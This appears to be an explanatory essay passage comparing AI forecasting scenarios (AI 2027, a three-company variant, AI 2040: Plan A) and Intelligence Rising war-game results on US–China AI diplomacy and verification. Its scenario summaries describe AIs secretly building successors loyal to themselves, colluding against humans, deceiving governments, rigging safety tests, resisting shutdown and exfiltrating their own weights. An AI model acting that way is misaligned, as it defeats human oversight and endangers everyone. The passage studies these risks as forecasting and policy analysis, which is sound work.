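OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 secretly builds it to protect Agent-4.

By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China is desperate for both countries to slow down. The General Secretary understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers' warnings about misalignment also frighten him. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees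 with them.

In October, the lead is too short for the United States to risk stopping. A month later it is longer, and the Americans treat this as a reason to keep going. Aschenbrenner hopes that a government with a comfortable lead would use some of it to work on safety. AI 2027, an attempt to imagine how officials would behave, depicts the opposite, at least once they believe their AI is safe.

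Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. In 2028 it convinces the military that China is using AI to build new weapons and prepare a nuclear first strike, while DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese model, makes the same argument to Beijing about America. Both systems are misaligned, and they have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. The resulting arms race helps them because both countries give AI control of weapons and factories. By the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month.

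In 2029 the two governments agree to end the build-up. Their AIs have proposed to replace themselves with a new system, Consensus-1, which the governments believe is designed to help both countries flourish. America replaces its old AI with the new one while international monitors watch, and China does the same. But Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it wipes out humanity.

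The treaty fails even though both countries keep to it. Monitors can confirm which system is running on the chips but not what that system is trying to achieve, and both governments have relied on the AIs to explain its goals.

### If the committee slows down

After the opposite vote, OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating privately and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in English that researchers can read, so it can't plot for long without somebody noticing. The switch slows OpenBrain a lot, because Safer-1 accelerates AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

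To protect the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act in November to close the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Their leaders agree in return for a role in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, which is five times DeepCent's share. The result looks like the national project Aschenbrenner predicted, except that the government creates it to make up for time spent on safety.

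By December the two countries' models are about equally good. Each country is attacking the other's computers. American attacks, and China's precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25%. AI now does all the research in both countries, so brilliant Chinese scientists can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. China's leaders fear that America's fivefold advantage in compute will soon give it a lead they can't close. They want both countries to slow down, and they are considering war if America refuses.

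Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. In an appendix, AI Futures Project describes how each country could check that the other was keeping an agreement. The simplest way is to switch the chips off and send inspectors to confirm it. A country that hid 5% of its chips could then do research at only about 5% of the earlier speed. That might not matter at first, but it would eventually favour whichever side was better at hiding chips. A less disruptive method would attach a tamper-resistant device to each registered chip to report what it was doing. Large monitored data centres could then keep working, and small secret ones would struggle to compete with them.

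Engineers in both countries are already developing such tools and think they could work. But neither government is convinced that the tools would catch cheating, and neither wants to appear to give in. The two governments reach no agreement, and America tightens its export controls again.

China now faces the dilemma America faced in October. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It chooses a safety method that is supposed to take almost no time, and the method doesn't work. America's extra compute lets OpenBrain be more careful, but it also puts DeepCent under the same pressure that makes OpenBrain race in the other ending.

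By February 2028 OpenBrain has a speed-up of 200 against DeepCent's 150, and American attacks are slowing China by 40%. The President asks Safer-3, OpenBrain's latest model, for advice. It describes three options: hold back and let China win, race to an overwhelming advantage at the risk of nuclear war, or make a deal that gives each country most of what it wants. He chooses to race because he thinks that if China goes to war, the two countries can probably reach a deal before it turns nuclear.

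The slowdown lasts a few months and involves only one company, and the two countries never agree to slow down together. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April with a model called Safer-4. Some researchers beg for more time to check it, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind.

At a summit in June, AI systems advise both delegations. American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal to China and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed, but run them in their own data centres, where DeepCent-2 may already be in charge of security, and the results clear DeepCent-2.

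In July, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing about China and asks what Safer-4 would give for its cooperation. They agree to divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4 and the United States because they are stronger, and the rest to DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 leaves Earth to Safer-4 and, for a few per cent more, agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government if it wants to.

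The AIs also write a public peace treaty. A new system, again called Consensus-1, will enforce both the treaty and the private bargain. America and China replace their chips, at the same pace, with chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI. According to AI Futures Project, neither could safely back out halfway. If each country had replaced 30% of its systems, one that broke the treaty would have to fight all of its opponent's systems and 30% of its own. Both countries still have to trust whoever designed Consensus-1, even though they don't have to rely on each other's goodwill.

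Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole bargain, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Around 2030, protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its crackdown. The Communist Party falls in a bloodless coup, elections follow, and countries join a world government that America controls.

### Why diplomacy fails in both endings

China's leaders want a mutual slowdown in August 2027 and again in each ending, but American officials refuse each time. In August they think they can extend their lead, and by November in the race ending they think they are about to win. In December in the slowdown ending, the countries are level and neither can be sure of winning, but distrust and pride still prevent a deal. The two countries make peace only after their AIs have agreed on terms with each other. Humanity's fate then depends on whether the American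 AI is aligned, since DeepCent-2 betrays China in both endings.

Even the hopeful ending is a disaster for the Chinese government, so officials in Beijing who expected either ending would have a strong reason to act before 2028. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's text to make it more engaging, discusses this danger in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A country about to get nuclear weapons first has an incentive to use them immediately, and its rival has an incentive to do something desperate beforehand. If America were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, he writes, China might consider attacking American data centres. In the best case, the danger would give both countries a reason to make a deal.

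In AI 2027, China discusses invading Taiwan and makes vague nuclear threats, but it does not act in time, and OpenBrain reaches superintelligence without a war. The absence of war may be one of the less certain parts of the forecast, since some runs of the team's current exercise do lead to war.

Alexander also writes that if AI produced reliable lie detectors for people, leaders could prove that they meant to keep a treaty. But he says officials could get around this by lying to their president about the real plan and then sending the president to take the test. AI Futures Project adds that China wouldn't trust a lie detector built by American AI, and that a misaligned Chinese AI could sabotage one built in China. The detector would therefore help only governments that already had an AI they could trust.

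### Doubts about the slowdown ending

AI Futures Project criticizes its own slowdown ending. The team describes it as muddling through, helped by luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people who win power struggles, and concedes that it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment. In this ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 in the autumn and has an aligned model, Safer-2, by January. If this had taken a year, OpenBrain would have had to choose again between safety and its position against China. The team says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like this ending, and asks them to describe in detail what success would look like.

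In this ending, the American victory also leaves a committee of roughly 10 to 20 executives and officials in control of superintelligence. The team finds it plausible that the committee would return power to democratic institutions, but also that it would keep power indefinitely.

Alexander doubts that robots and weapons would arrive as quickly as they do in AI 2027, although he thinks his colleagues have researched the question carefully. American industry took about three years to convert to war production in the 1940s, while superintelligence manages something similar in about one year in the scenario. A slower conversion would delay new weapons and give diplomats more time, but it would do less to calm fears about cyberattacks, which don't need factories.

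### The race with three American front-runners

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant of the story that changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two domestic rivals only one month behind it, because by early 2026 several American companies seemed to be competing for the lead. Agent-4 also resists being shut down, which the team thinks is plausible for a misaligned system that capable. Smaller changes make alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent.

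China starts more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2. This time the American companies are also racing one another, and one of them releases a model whose faulty software update kills four hospital patients. But with several companies, it is easier to stop one. When evidence against Agent-4 emerges, the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, and the country can turn to Elara-3, a less capable but apparently safer model from Elaris Labs. For the first time, the American government seriously considers a pause with China.

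By then, Agent-4 has helped Chinese hackers steal its own weights and has formed an alliance with the leading Chinese AI. America falls behind China for the first time. Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself online, and more than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start using it because they fear depending on the United States. In December 2027 Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

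This crisis also ends with a bargain between AIs. The Chinese AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter for America and its allies. Governments sign a treaty that initially shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute, and they later put a new Consensus-1 in charge of enforcing it. As in the slowdown ending, the White House knows about the private bargain and Beijing doesn't.

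The variant's main writer was surprised that it turned out so much like the slowdown ending, but admits borrowing Consensus-1 from AI 2027. The similarity might reflect how such a contest would really end, or only a lack of imagination. Because the variant reuses AI 2027's solution, the similarity is weak evidence that AIs would settle such a contest this way. The variant is more useful for showing that a pause by one American company depends on its domestic rivals as well as on China.

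### How much the dates matter

The team set the variant in 2027 to avoid changing too many assumptions at once. They had already added a note to AI 2027 in November 2025 to correct the impression that they knew when AGI would arrive. In early 2026 they still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but by July, AI 2040 gave 2030 as the date for superintelligence without a deal.

They argue that the course of the variant depends more on how fast AI improves once it takes over AI research than on when this begins, and that many of the same things would happen in 2030 or 2035. This is persuasive for the two-month gap, which matters so much only because research has sped up, but less so for diplomacy. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the treaty in the variant works only because people had invested in verification tools beforehand. In AI 2027, the two governments reach December 2027 with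 tools that neither trusts. A few more years would give both countries time to test those tools and American companies time to make their models harder to steal.

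## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario of a verified US–China deal

AI 2040: Plan A and AI 2027, both by AI Futures Project, start on a similar course. In Plan A, however, an American president proposes the slowdown that officials in AI 2027 keep refusing, and China accepts. The two governments agree in 2029 to stop automated AI research from accelerating out of control, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

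The deal is a recommendation, but the team tries to predict what would follow if governments made it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't one of its six authors, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good decisions in the scenario, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America. Because the scenario assumes that Washington wants a deal, it can help to show whether one would hold but not how likely Washington is to want it. The authors' individual estimates of the chance that Plan A happens range from 3 to 15%, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* gives their figure for Plan D, in which the race continues, as 25 to 50%.

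The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe in plausible detail how they would succeed. It compares the exercise to the US military war-gaming a conflict over Taiwan.

### Why each government signs

By the late 2020s, a series of alarming new models has convinced American officials that they are losing control of events. They won't slow down alone, because their analysts warn that China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. So the President proposes to China that the two countries regulate AI together.

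China's leaders similarly worry that AI is moving too fast and disrupting society, and they can't rule out that it will kill everyone. They are also losing, so a deal that holds both countries at the same level would turn a probable defeat into a tie. Alexander writes that the team spent a lot of time on this step because the Chinese government has to act believably. The argument works best when China is clearly behind and knows it, because a tie would be worth less to leaders who thought they were about to catch up or steal what they needed.

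The United States gives up more than China in the deal, since it is ahead. AI Futures Project doesn't think the lead is worth much, because it expects the winner of a race to be only slightly ahead and unwilling to slow down for safety. It also argues that if a company aligned its systems, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that America could build a lead of a year or two and use it well has much less reason to accept parity with China.

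Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about where to begin. In an August 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he favoured setting American domestic rules first and then inviting China to match them. The United States could start without China's consent, but it would have to slow its own companies for a while with no promise from China, which the analysts in the scenario warn against.

### What the deal allows

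Under the deal, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but they have to do so in monitored data centres and keep their models below a capability ceiling. The two governments raise the ceiling together, at the same rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. Other countries have little formal say, but they accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

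In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling when AI reaches the level of the greatest human geniuses. They think they can still contain AI at that level even if it is misaligned. The data centres' network connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do and refer anything suspicious to humans. Developers also keep the models' reasoning in a form people can read, since they no longer have to sacrifice readability to win a race.

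The stolen model in AI 2027 is a file of about three terabytes. For such a file to take 20 years to leave a site, outgoing network traffic would have to be limited to about 5 kilobytes a second, far less than a data centre with paying customers has to send. Either the models of the 2030s are much larger, or the operators have to make sure that nobody can hide weights in the ordinary traffic.

AI systems set to watch one another could also conspire, as the American and Chinese systems do against both governments in the team's AI 2027. Alexander responds that systems at this level would be less able to sustain such a plot than a superintelligence. Researchers would also build deliberately misaligned models under tight guard to learn how they behave and whether they could escape. If a system did escape, people would be ready to bargain with it as well as fight it.

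Billions of AIs contained in this way work on the alignment problem for several years. Around 2040, once people are confident that they have AIs they can trust, they give those AIs the final say over the most dangerous decisions, including launching nuclear weapons. Elected and party leaders still run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this timing is for the sake of the story, and that he would wait if the trusted AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure.

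### Publishing the research

Under the deal, all AI research becomes public, but model weights do not. AI Futures Project calls this total research transparency and intends it to let governments see what companies are working on and enforce the rules. It is also meant to let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so that no single company ends up in control, and to give companies less reason to race for new methods, since they would have to tell their competitors about them.

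Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives another reason for transparency in *total research transparency would be nice*. If outsiders knew exactly how a company had trained a model, the company would find it much harder to secretly train the model to be loyal to it, which matters if an army depends on the model. But Cotra also points out that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out very valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would give away much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system, in which independent auditors see what the public can't.

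Publishing the research largely removes one of the main sources of conflict in the other scenarios, because China can read the methods instead of stealing them. The model weights still need protection from thieves and from the models themselves.

It also means that governments can't expect to keep a dangerous algorithm secret. The consortium that runs the deal therefore tries to get most progress from larger training runs, which it can see and limit, and as little as possible from better algorithms. A new model design can spread in a single paper, but other advances are harder to pass on, such as large libraries of training tasks or software designed around particular chips.

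### How inspectors find the chips

In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau summarises the central claim as that AI governance has to become "a compute treaty, not a set of voluntary lab promises". Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to check for itself where the other's chips are and what they are being used for. *Introducing Plan A* describes the process in three steps.

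1. **New chips.** Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips, among them Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can make them, such as TSMC, Intel and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Nearly all are in the two countries or in places that depend on them. The governments let these companies supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors to the factories.
2. **Existing chips.** Most are in data centres the size of small cities that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. The team estimates that they would find 98.5%.
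3. **Declared sites.** Both countries move their chips to licensed data centres, which the scenario calls whitesites. Each sends auditors to the other's sites to install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it.

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are calculating. Chips can have security functions that record their own activity. Inspectors can also tap the cables that carry data between chips, or use separate sensors to measure how much power the chips draw, which changes with the kind of work they do. If inspectors use several independent methods, a cheat who evades one must still evade the others. Inspectors must normally do all this without learning a company's secrets, which is one of the harder parts of designing such a system. It is easier if the research is already public, because there are fewer secrets to protect.

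Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, agree that it isn't ready yet. Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that America could not yet confidently check whether China had stopped. On both views, the deal depends on somebody doing this work before it is signed. If a crisis came first, the governments would have to rely on cruder measures, such as switching the chips off and sending people to look.

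### Violations and disputes

To deter either country from breaking the deal, both deliberately enter what AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase is adapted from the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. In the scenario, each country threatens the other's data centres, so a country that left the deal to race would expect to lose the compute it needed. Moving nearly every chip to a declared site makes the threat easier to carry out, since each government knows where the other's chips are.

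A threat that large is of little use against small or doubtful violations. Neither president is likely to destroy a foreign data centre because a company trained a model slightly above the ceiling, or because inspectors had to wait three days at a gate. A government that wanted to test the deal would presumably start with small breaches like these.

Some disputes in the scenario don't involve cheating. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning at work from small amounts of data. Because all research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice. The method could be very lucrative, but regulators decide whether a model is safe by studying it before release, and their findings might not hold if the model later picked up new abilities. The President and Xi Jinping settle the matter themselves. The critique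 *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario has no procedure for resolving such conflicts.

This is a serious gap, because capability ceilings need constant interpretation. People can disagree in good faith about whether a research result is dangerous, which makes a ceiling harder to verify than a missile count. In the scenario, the deal survives 2031 because the two leaders are on good enough terms to settle the question themselves, but it has to outlast both of them.

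### Could a secret project win?

If China signed the deal but hid as many chips as it could, inspectors who found 98.5% of its chips would miss 1.5%. In AI 2027, China has the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips in mid-2026, and 1.5% of that would be 45,000. By 2029, both the total and the number hidden would be larger.

To win, the secret project would first need electricity, buildings and expert staff that nobody noticed for years. It would have to automate AI research and reach superintelligence on its small stock of chips, since inspectors in the factories would make it hard to get more. Then it would have to turn superintelligence into a decisive advantage before the other country found out and responded. By the mid-2030s, both countries have genius-level AI running openly on nearly all the world's chips, which they could use to look for cheating or defend themselves.

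Without the deal, superintelligence is about a year away when the governments act, but that year's progress assumes the compute of a whole industry. If research moved in proportion to compute, a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would take about 67 years to do the same work. The team's estimate, as Alexander reports it, is somewhat more than a decade. A shorter figure makes sense because the project could use everything that other researchers publish and would get more out of the same chips as methods improved. Even so, it would finish in the 2040s, after the deal has served its purpose. "AI 2040: Plan A" puts the probability that a secret project would succeed in this scenario at under 10%.

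The estimate depends on compute remaining the main constraint. If someone discovered how to train a dangerous system on a few hundred chips, finding 98.5% of all chips would do little to prevent it. Some critics therefore think the plan has its priorities backwards. These critics would punish researchers for sharing important discoveries, because every government and laboratory would get a published breakthrough at once.

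If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories but the findings were kept secret, both governments would learn of a breakthrough, and each could use it without the other knowing. One of the scenario's authors has also replied that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, although he was open to stricter measures if governments would adopt them. Neither side of this debate has a good answer to a simple route to superintelligence that needs few resources. Plan A relies on no such route being found before about 2040.

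A country could also gain from the deal without breaking its rules. China could comply fully while the ceiling held American companies back and their published research helped Chinese companies catch up. If China then left the deal in 2035, it would start the new race level with the United States instead of behind. The estimate of under 10% covers only secret projects, so it doesn't include this strategy.

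AI Futures Project welcomes the loss of the American lead because it fears any single winner. That reasoning won't satisfy an American official whose main fear is a Chinese victory. For that official, the deal's value depends on whether China believes an American president would carry out the threat to destroy the data centres of a country that leaves.

### The alternatives, including a full halt

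AI Futures Project compares Plan A with other possible US responses. Under Plan D, companies keep racing, and the team doesn't expect humans to stay in control once the companies' AIs become superintelligent. Timewell summarizes Plan B as sabotaging China. This plan needs no agreement from Beijing and could preserve the American lead, so it appeals to anyone who thinks China would never keep a promise. But it would give China strong reasons to retaliate and no reason to accept inspections, and any time it gained would help only if American companies used it for safety.

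Plan S is a shutdown, whose supporters want to delay superintelligence for more than 25 years. Such a halt could ban large training runs and dangerous research while leaving people free to use today's AI. One author calls it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. It is also simpler, because the governments would not have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise a ceiling.

One argument against a long halt is that agreements weaken over time. Friedman reports that the team's analysis gives Plan A about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be a little over 6% a year, and the deal would have only about a 27% chance of lasting 20 years in good order. *Introducing Plan A* points to nuclear agreements as examples. START and its successor New START limited American and Russian weapons for decades, but Russia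 suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a halt on AI broke down after 20 years and nobody had used the time well, the race would resume with better chips.

A halt also makes cheating more rewarding. If the rest of the world stopped, a hidden project with 100,000 chips might eventually overtake it. The same project has little to gain under Plan A, because legal development continues and everyone else has far more compute and increasingly capable AI.

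Some readers have suggested a stronger measure: dismantling the chip industry by destroying its factories and the scarce lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors can find a new chip factory much more easily than a new algorithm. One Plan A author thinks this could work as well as Plan A or better, but worries about a hidden stock of old chips. He imagines that in 2040 the world is still negotiating how to restart AI, while a secret project has spent ten years making its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating research. A milder version would restrict only the supply of new chips. One supporter thinks that could provide an extra 15 to 30 years.

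The choice between Plan A and a halt depends largely on how hard alignment is. If genius-level AIs can solve alignment in about five years, a longer delay mostly adds risk. If they can't, or if they are too dangerous to use, Plan A brings the world close to superintelligence without a solution and with very large numbers of capable machines already in use.

### The politics

Most critics focus on the first step. Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, personal interest and greed. When Semafor asked about the presentation, Kokotajlo said the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped people with more political skill would turn the analysis into something compelling.

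That is a fair defence of the technical work, because governments that wanted a deal would need an inspection scheme, and somebody has to design it before they ask for it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi considers the authors too optimistic but not crazy, and adds that a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely. This shows that one surprising event doesn't make a story absurd, but Plan A needs a long run of good American decisions. Its authors' odds of 3 to 15% already reflect that.

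Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He and his brother had interviewed senior arms-control negotiators, and they expect a deal only after a disaster. His example is an AI incident that cuts off electricity to 93 million people for a month and kills two million, after which Trump meets Xi and demands that China stop. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can leave it just as easily, which is how the United States left the Iran deal. A pact lasting from 2029 to 2040 would need presidential support across at least three terms.

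### The price of waiting

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits, including new medicines. Alexander takes this objection seriously because he thinks opposition to new technology has usually done harm. He answers that even with the slowdown, the world under Plan A would change faster than most optimists expect. Genius-level AI would cure cancer by about 2035, and a citizens' dividend would rise from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that roughly doubles every year.

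Growth on that scale would strain the deal. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years, and China would again have to fear defeat. The deal therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the parties can monitor. In effect, an agreement about chips has become an agreement about factories, robots and the balance of economic power, which are all harder to measure.

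thezvi thinks the rest of the plan would work even if AI had much smaller economic effects, and Semafor argues that even the AI of 2026 could support years of growth as companies learned to use it. Slower growth would put less strain on the balance between the two countries, but it would also leave less new wealth to win over the companies, voters and other governments expected to wait under the deal. Alexander admits that his whole argument is wrong if AI leads only to a few useful inventions in the 2040s.

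### If the deal breaks down

The deal's total research transparency can't be undone. Before the deal, a few companies are close to superintelligence. If the deal collapsed in the mid-2030s, dozens of companies in many countries would know how to build genius-level AI, and several might be able to go further. The race could then resume with more competitors than before.

AI Futures Project would answer that a crowded race is less likely to end with one person in charge, and that destroying the data centres would slow everyone down. Before the collapse, researchers would also have produced safety research that nobody has today. Axios quotes Kokotajlo saying that delay gives society "more time to prepare". The value of that time depends on when the deal collapses. A deal that failed in 2032 would have spread the methods before researchers had genius-level AI to help them study alignment, while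 one that failed in 2039 might already have achieved most of its purpose.

### What changes from AI 2027

AI 2040 keeps AI 2027's assumptions about how fast AI improves once it does AI research itself, how hard it is to align, and how companies behave if nobody stops them. China is again behind the US and open to an agreement.

In AI 2040: Plan A, superintelligence would arrive about two years later than in AI 2027 if there were no deal. Unlike in AI 2027, verification tools are ready soon after the governments sign. Secrecy has also ended, which removes much of the reason for espionage. The largest change is that the team assumes a wise US President. The team gives Plan A low odds, which suggests that it still considers the officials in AI 2027 more realistic.

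## Intelligence Rising: role-plays in which people play China

In Intelligence Rising, the game that grew out of the first role-plays by Avin and colleagues, one group of people tries to win as China while another tries to win as the United States. In AI 2027 and AI 2040, by contrast, one team of writers decides what both governments do. The fullest account of the game's results is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), a *Futures* article about 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

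### How a game works

Players form four teams: the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. By 2025 the companies could also be OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A team usually has two or three players. A full game takes four to five hours, and each turn stands for two years.

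Each team has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (armed force), cyber power and budget. In each turn it can take two policy actions of any kind its players think of, such as bribing a rival's engineers or blockading Taiwan. It also assigns its research capacity to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances must come before others. The teams bargain and then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. They can make any move in secret. All the moves take effect at once, and the facilitator works out what happens.

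Radically transformative AI, the game's counterpart to AGI, is at the top of the tree. It would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and it can be either a single system pursuing goals or a broad set of AI services.

Dice determine much of what the players can't control. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it had put into a project, so more talent made success more likely but never certain. The success of theft and sabotage depends on each side's cyber power and on the dice. Two teams can pool their cyber power for defence and still lose their secrets. The facilitator uses judgement to decide the outcome of most other actions. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, for example, it must pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or the courts. Every second turn, a dice roll decides an American election,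 and the odds depend on unemployment, foreign interference and the state of the economy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no comparable check on the Chinese government.

When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it will comply or cheat. The more effort the teams have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat.

A team that deploys radically transformative AI then rolls to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone. Two careful governments that both deploy therefore create more risk than either would alone. If every system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one system, 64% with two, and about 51% with three.

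A team can also win earlier by getting far enough ahead in soft, hard or cyber power. This rule rewards dominance. The designers also built in fast technical progress and companies that outpace governments unless the governments act early. The players decide whom to trust, what to hide, whether to attack and whether to deploy.

### What the facilitators recall from 43 games

The *Futures* article reports the memories of three facilitators, who ran 20, 19 and 15 of the 43 games, some of them jointly. They had filled in forms after only 17 games. A fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games, asked them to list answers to three questions individually, and then led a session in which they grouped the answers. Nobody coded records of the games, so most of the article's frequencies are rough.

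| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| A team stole model weights or algorithmic secrets | Among the most common events |
| Governments raced by backing companies | Most games |
| Governments raced directly, often after nationalising companies | A large minority |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the front-runner | "Quite a few" games |
| China invaded Taiwan to seize TSMC's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
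| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly | Few games, and somebody usually cheated |
| A team used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team ready to deploy held back because of imminent safety concerns | No game |

Theft often matters most at the end of Intelligence Rising, whereas in AI 2027 China steals a model early and then falls behind again. The facilitators were surprised how often one bloc led in research late in the game while the other led in cyber power. The second bloc could then steal the first one's work in the final turn and catch up after trailing for hours. A government can also build up cyber power in secret, whereas other teams see a military build-up. Players seemed to think cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force. The facilitators found a cyber build-up more destabilising than a military one.

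In the games, conflicts over chips slowed AI development but did not stop it. If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, American companies had to rely on the few chip factories elsewhere, and China sometimes gained compute by restarting captured Taiwanese factories. Trust between the governments fell either way. Even so, the facilitators say the conflict over Taiwan rarely decided a game. They also say war never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy AI hastily.

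Negotiations often began only when somebody was close to winning, and they usually failed. Teams did best when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Pausing before the last step on the technology tree also frequently led to better outcomes, though the facilitators consider such caution less realistic. When an American election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, players often dropped the previous government's commitments, and other countries stopped relying on American promises.

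The last row of the table is the most striking because many players came from backgrounds that had made them aware of AI risk, and in almost all games the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to wait. But a player who deploys an unsafe system loses only a game, and after spending an afternoon trying to win, has little reason to wait and finish second. The result shows how hard it is to stop at the end of a competition, even for people who know the arguments for stopping, but we can't infer from it how often a real company or government would make the same choice.

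### How the facilitators changed their minds

After four years, all three facilitators were much more worried that an AI race would lead to war. They had repeatedly watched the second-place team conclude that it was entitled to attack, because nothing guaranteed its country's independence once a rival had deployed advanced AI. Strong safety work did not prevent this, because a safe system could still impose American or Chinese values on everyone else.

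They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if a prior agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They say they are strongly committed to Western values, but they think losing the race while keeping those values would be far better than a global catastrophe. They now believe a good outcome often requires such an agreement, covering both democracies and non-democracies.

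Aschenbrenner would offer China a promise of non-interference only once America was clearly going to win. The facilitators' experience suggests that this would be too late, because the runner-up in their games attacks at about that point. They acknowledge that the winner could break a promise made earlier. They suggest building the commitment into the AI systems and letting outsiders check that developers have done so. This would require rivals to cooperate on their most sensitive military technology.

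### One game, from treaty to nuclear attack

The players of one online game later published accounts of it. China's player had played before and expected the others, who came from the same AI safety programme, to be kind people hoping for a happy ending. The player asked for the Chinese role to outmanoeuvre them. China started with five points of cyber power and America with four, and a team that stayed three points ahead of everyone else for a full round would win. China therefore began secretly building cyber power on the first turn.

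The two American players wanted to stop dangerous research. They first proposed that everyone publish their safety work, and over six years of game time this grew into a treaty called the Singapore Agreement. America would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all four teams would give up most research into more capable AI. The treaty provided no independent oversight. Other companies, controlled by the facilitator, hadn't signed it and continued their research. A naval clash near Taiwan halted the talks for a round, but the fighting died down because the agreement required peace.

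An earlier draft had required China to stop hacking and give up a point of cyber power. China's player left that line out of the final version, and an American player, short of time, signed without noticing.

When China came close to winning through cyber power, the American team decided to cheat. It told Alphabet that it would ignore the company's development of cyber weapons. Alphabet's player saw a chance to build AGI instead, reasoning that somebody else soon would and that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research. He wanted to do it in secret, but he misunderstood the rules and did it openly. The American team had already used both of its actions for the turn, and it did nothing in the roughly two minutes it had to respond.

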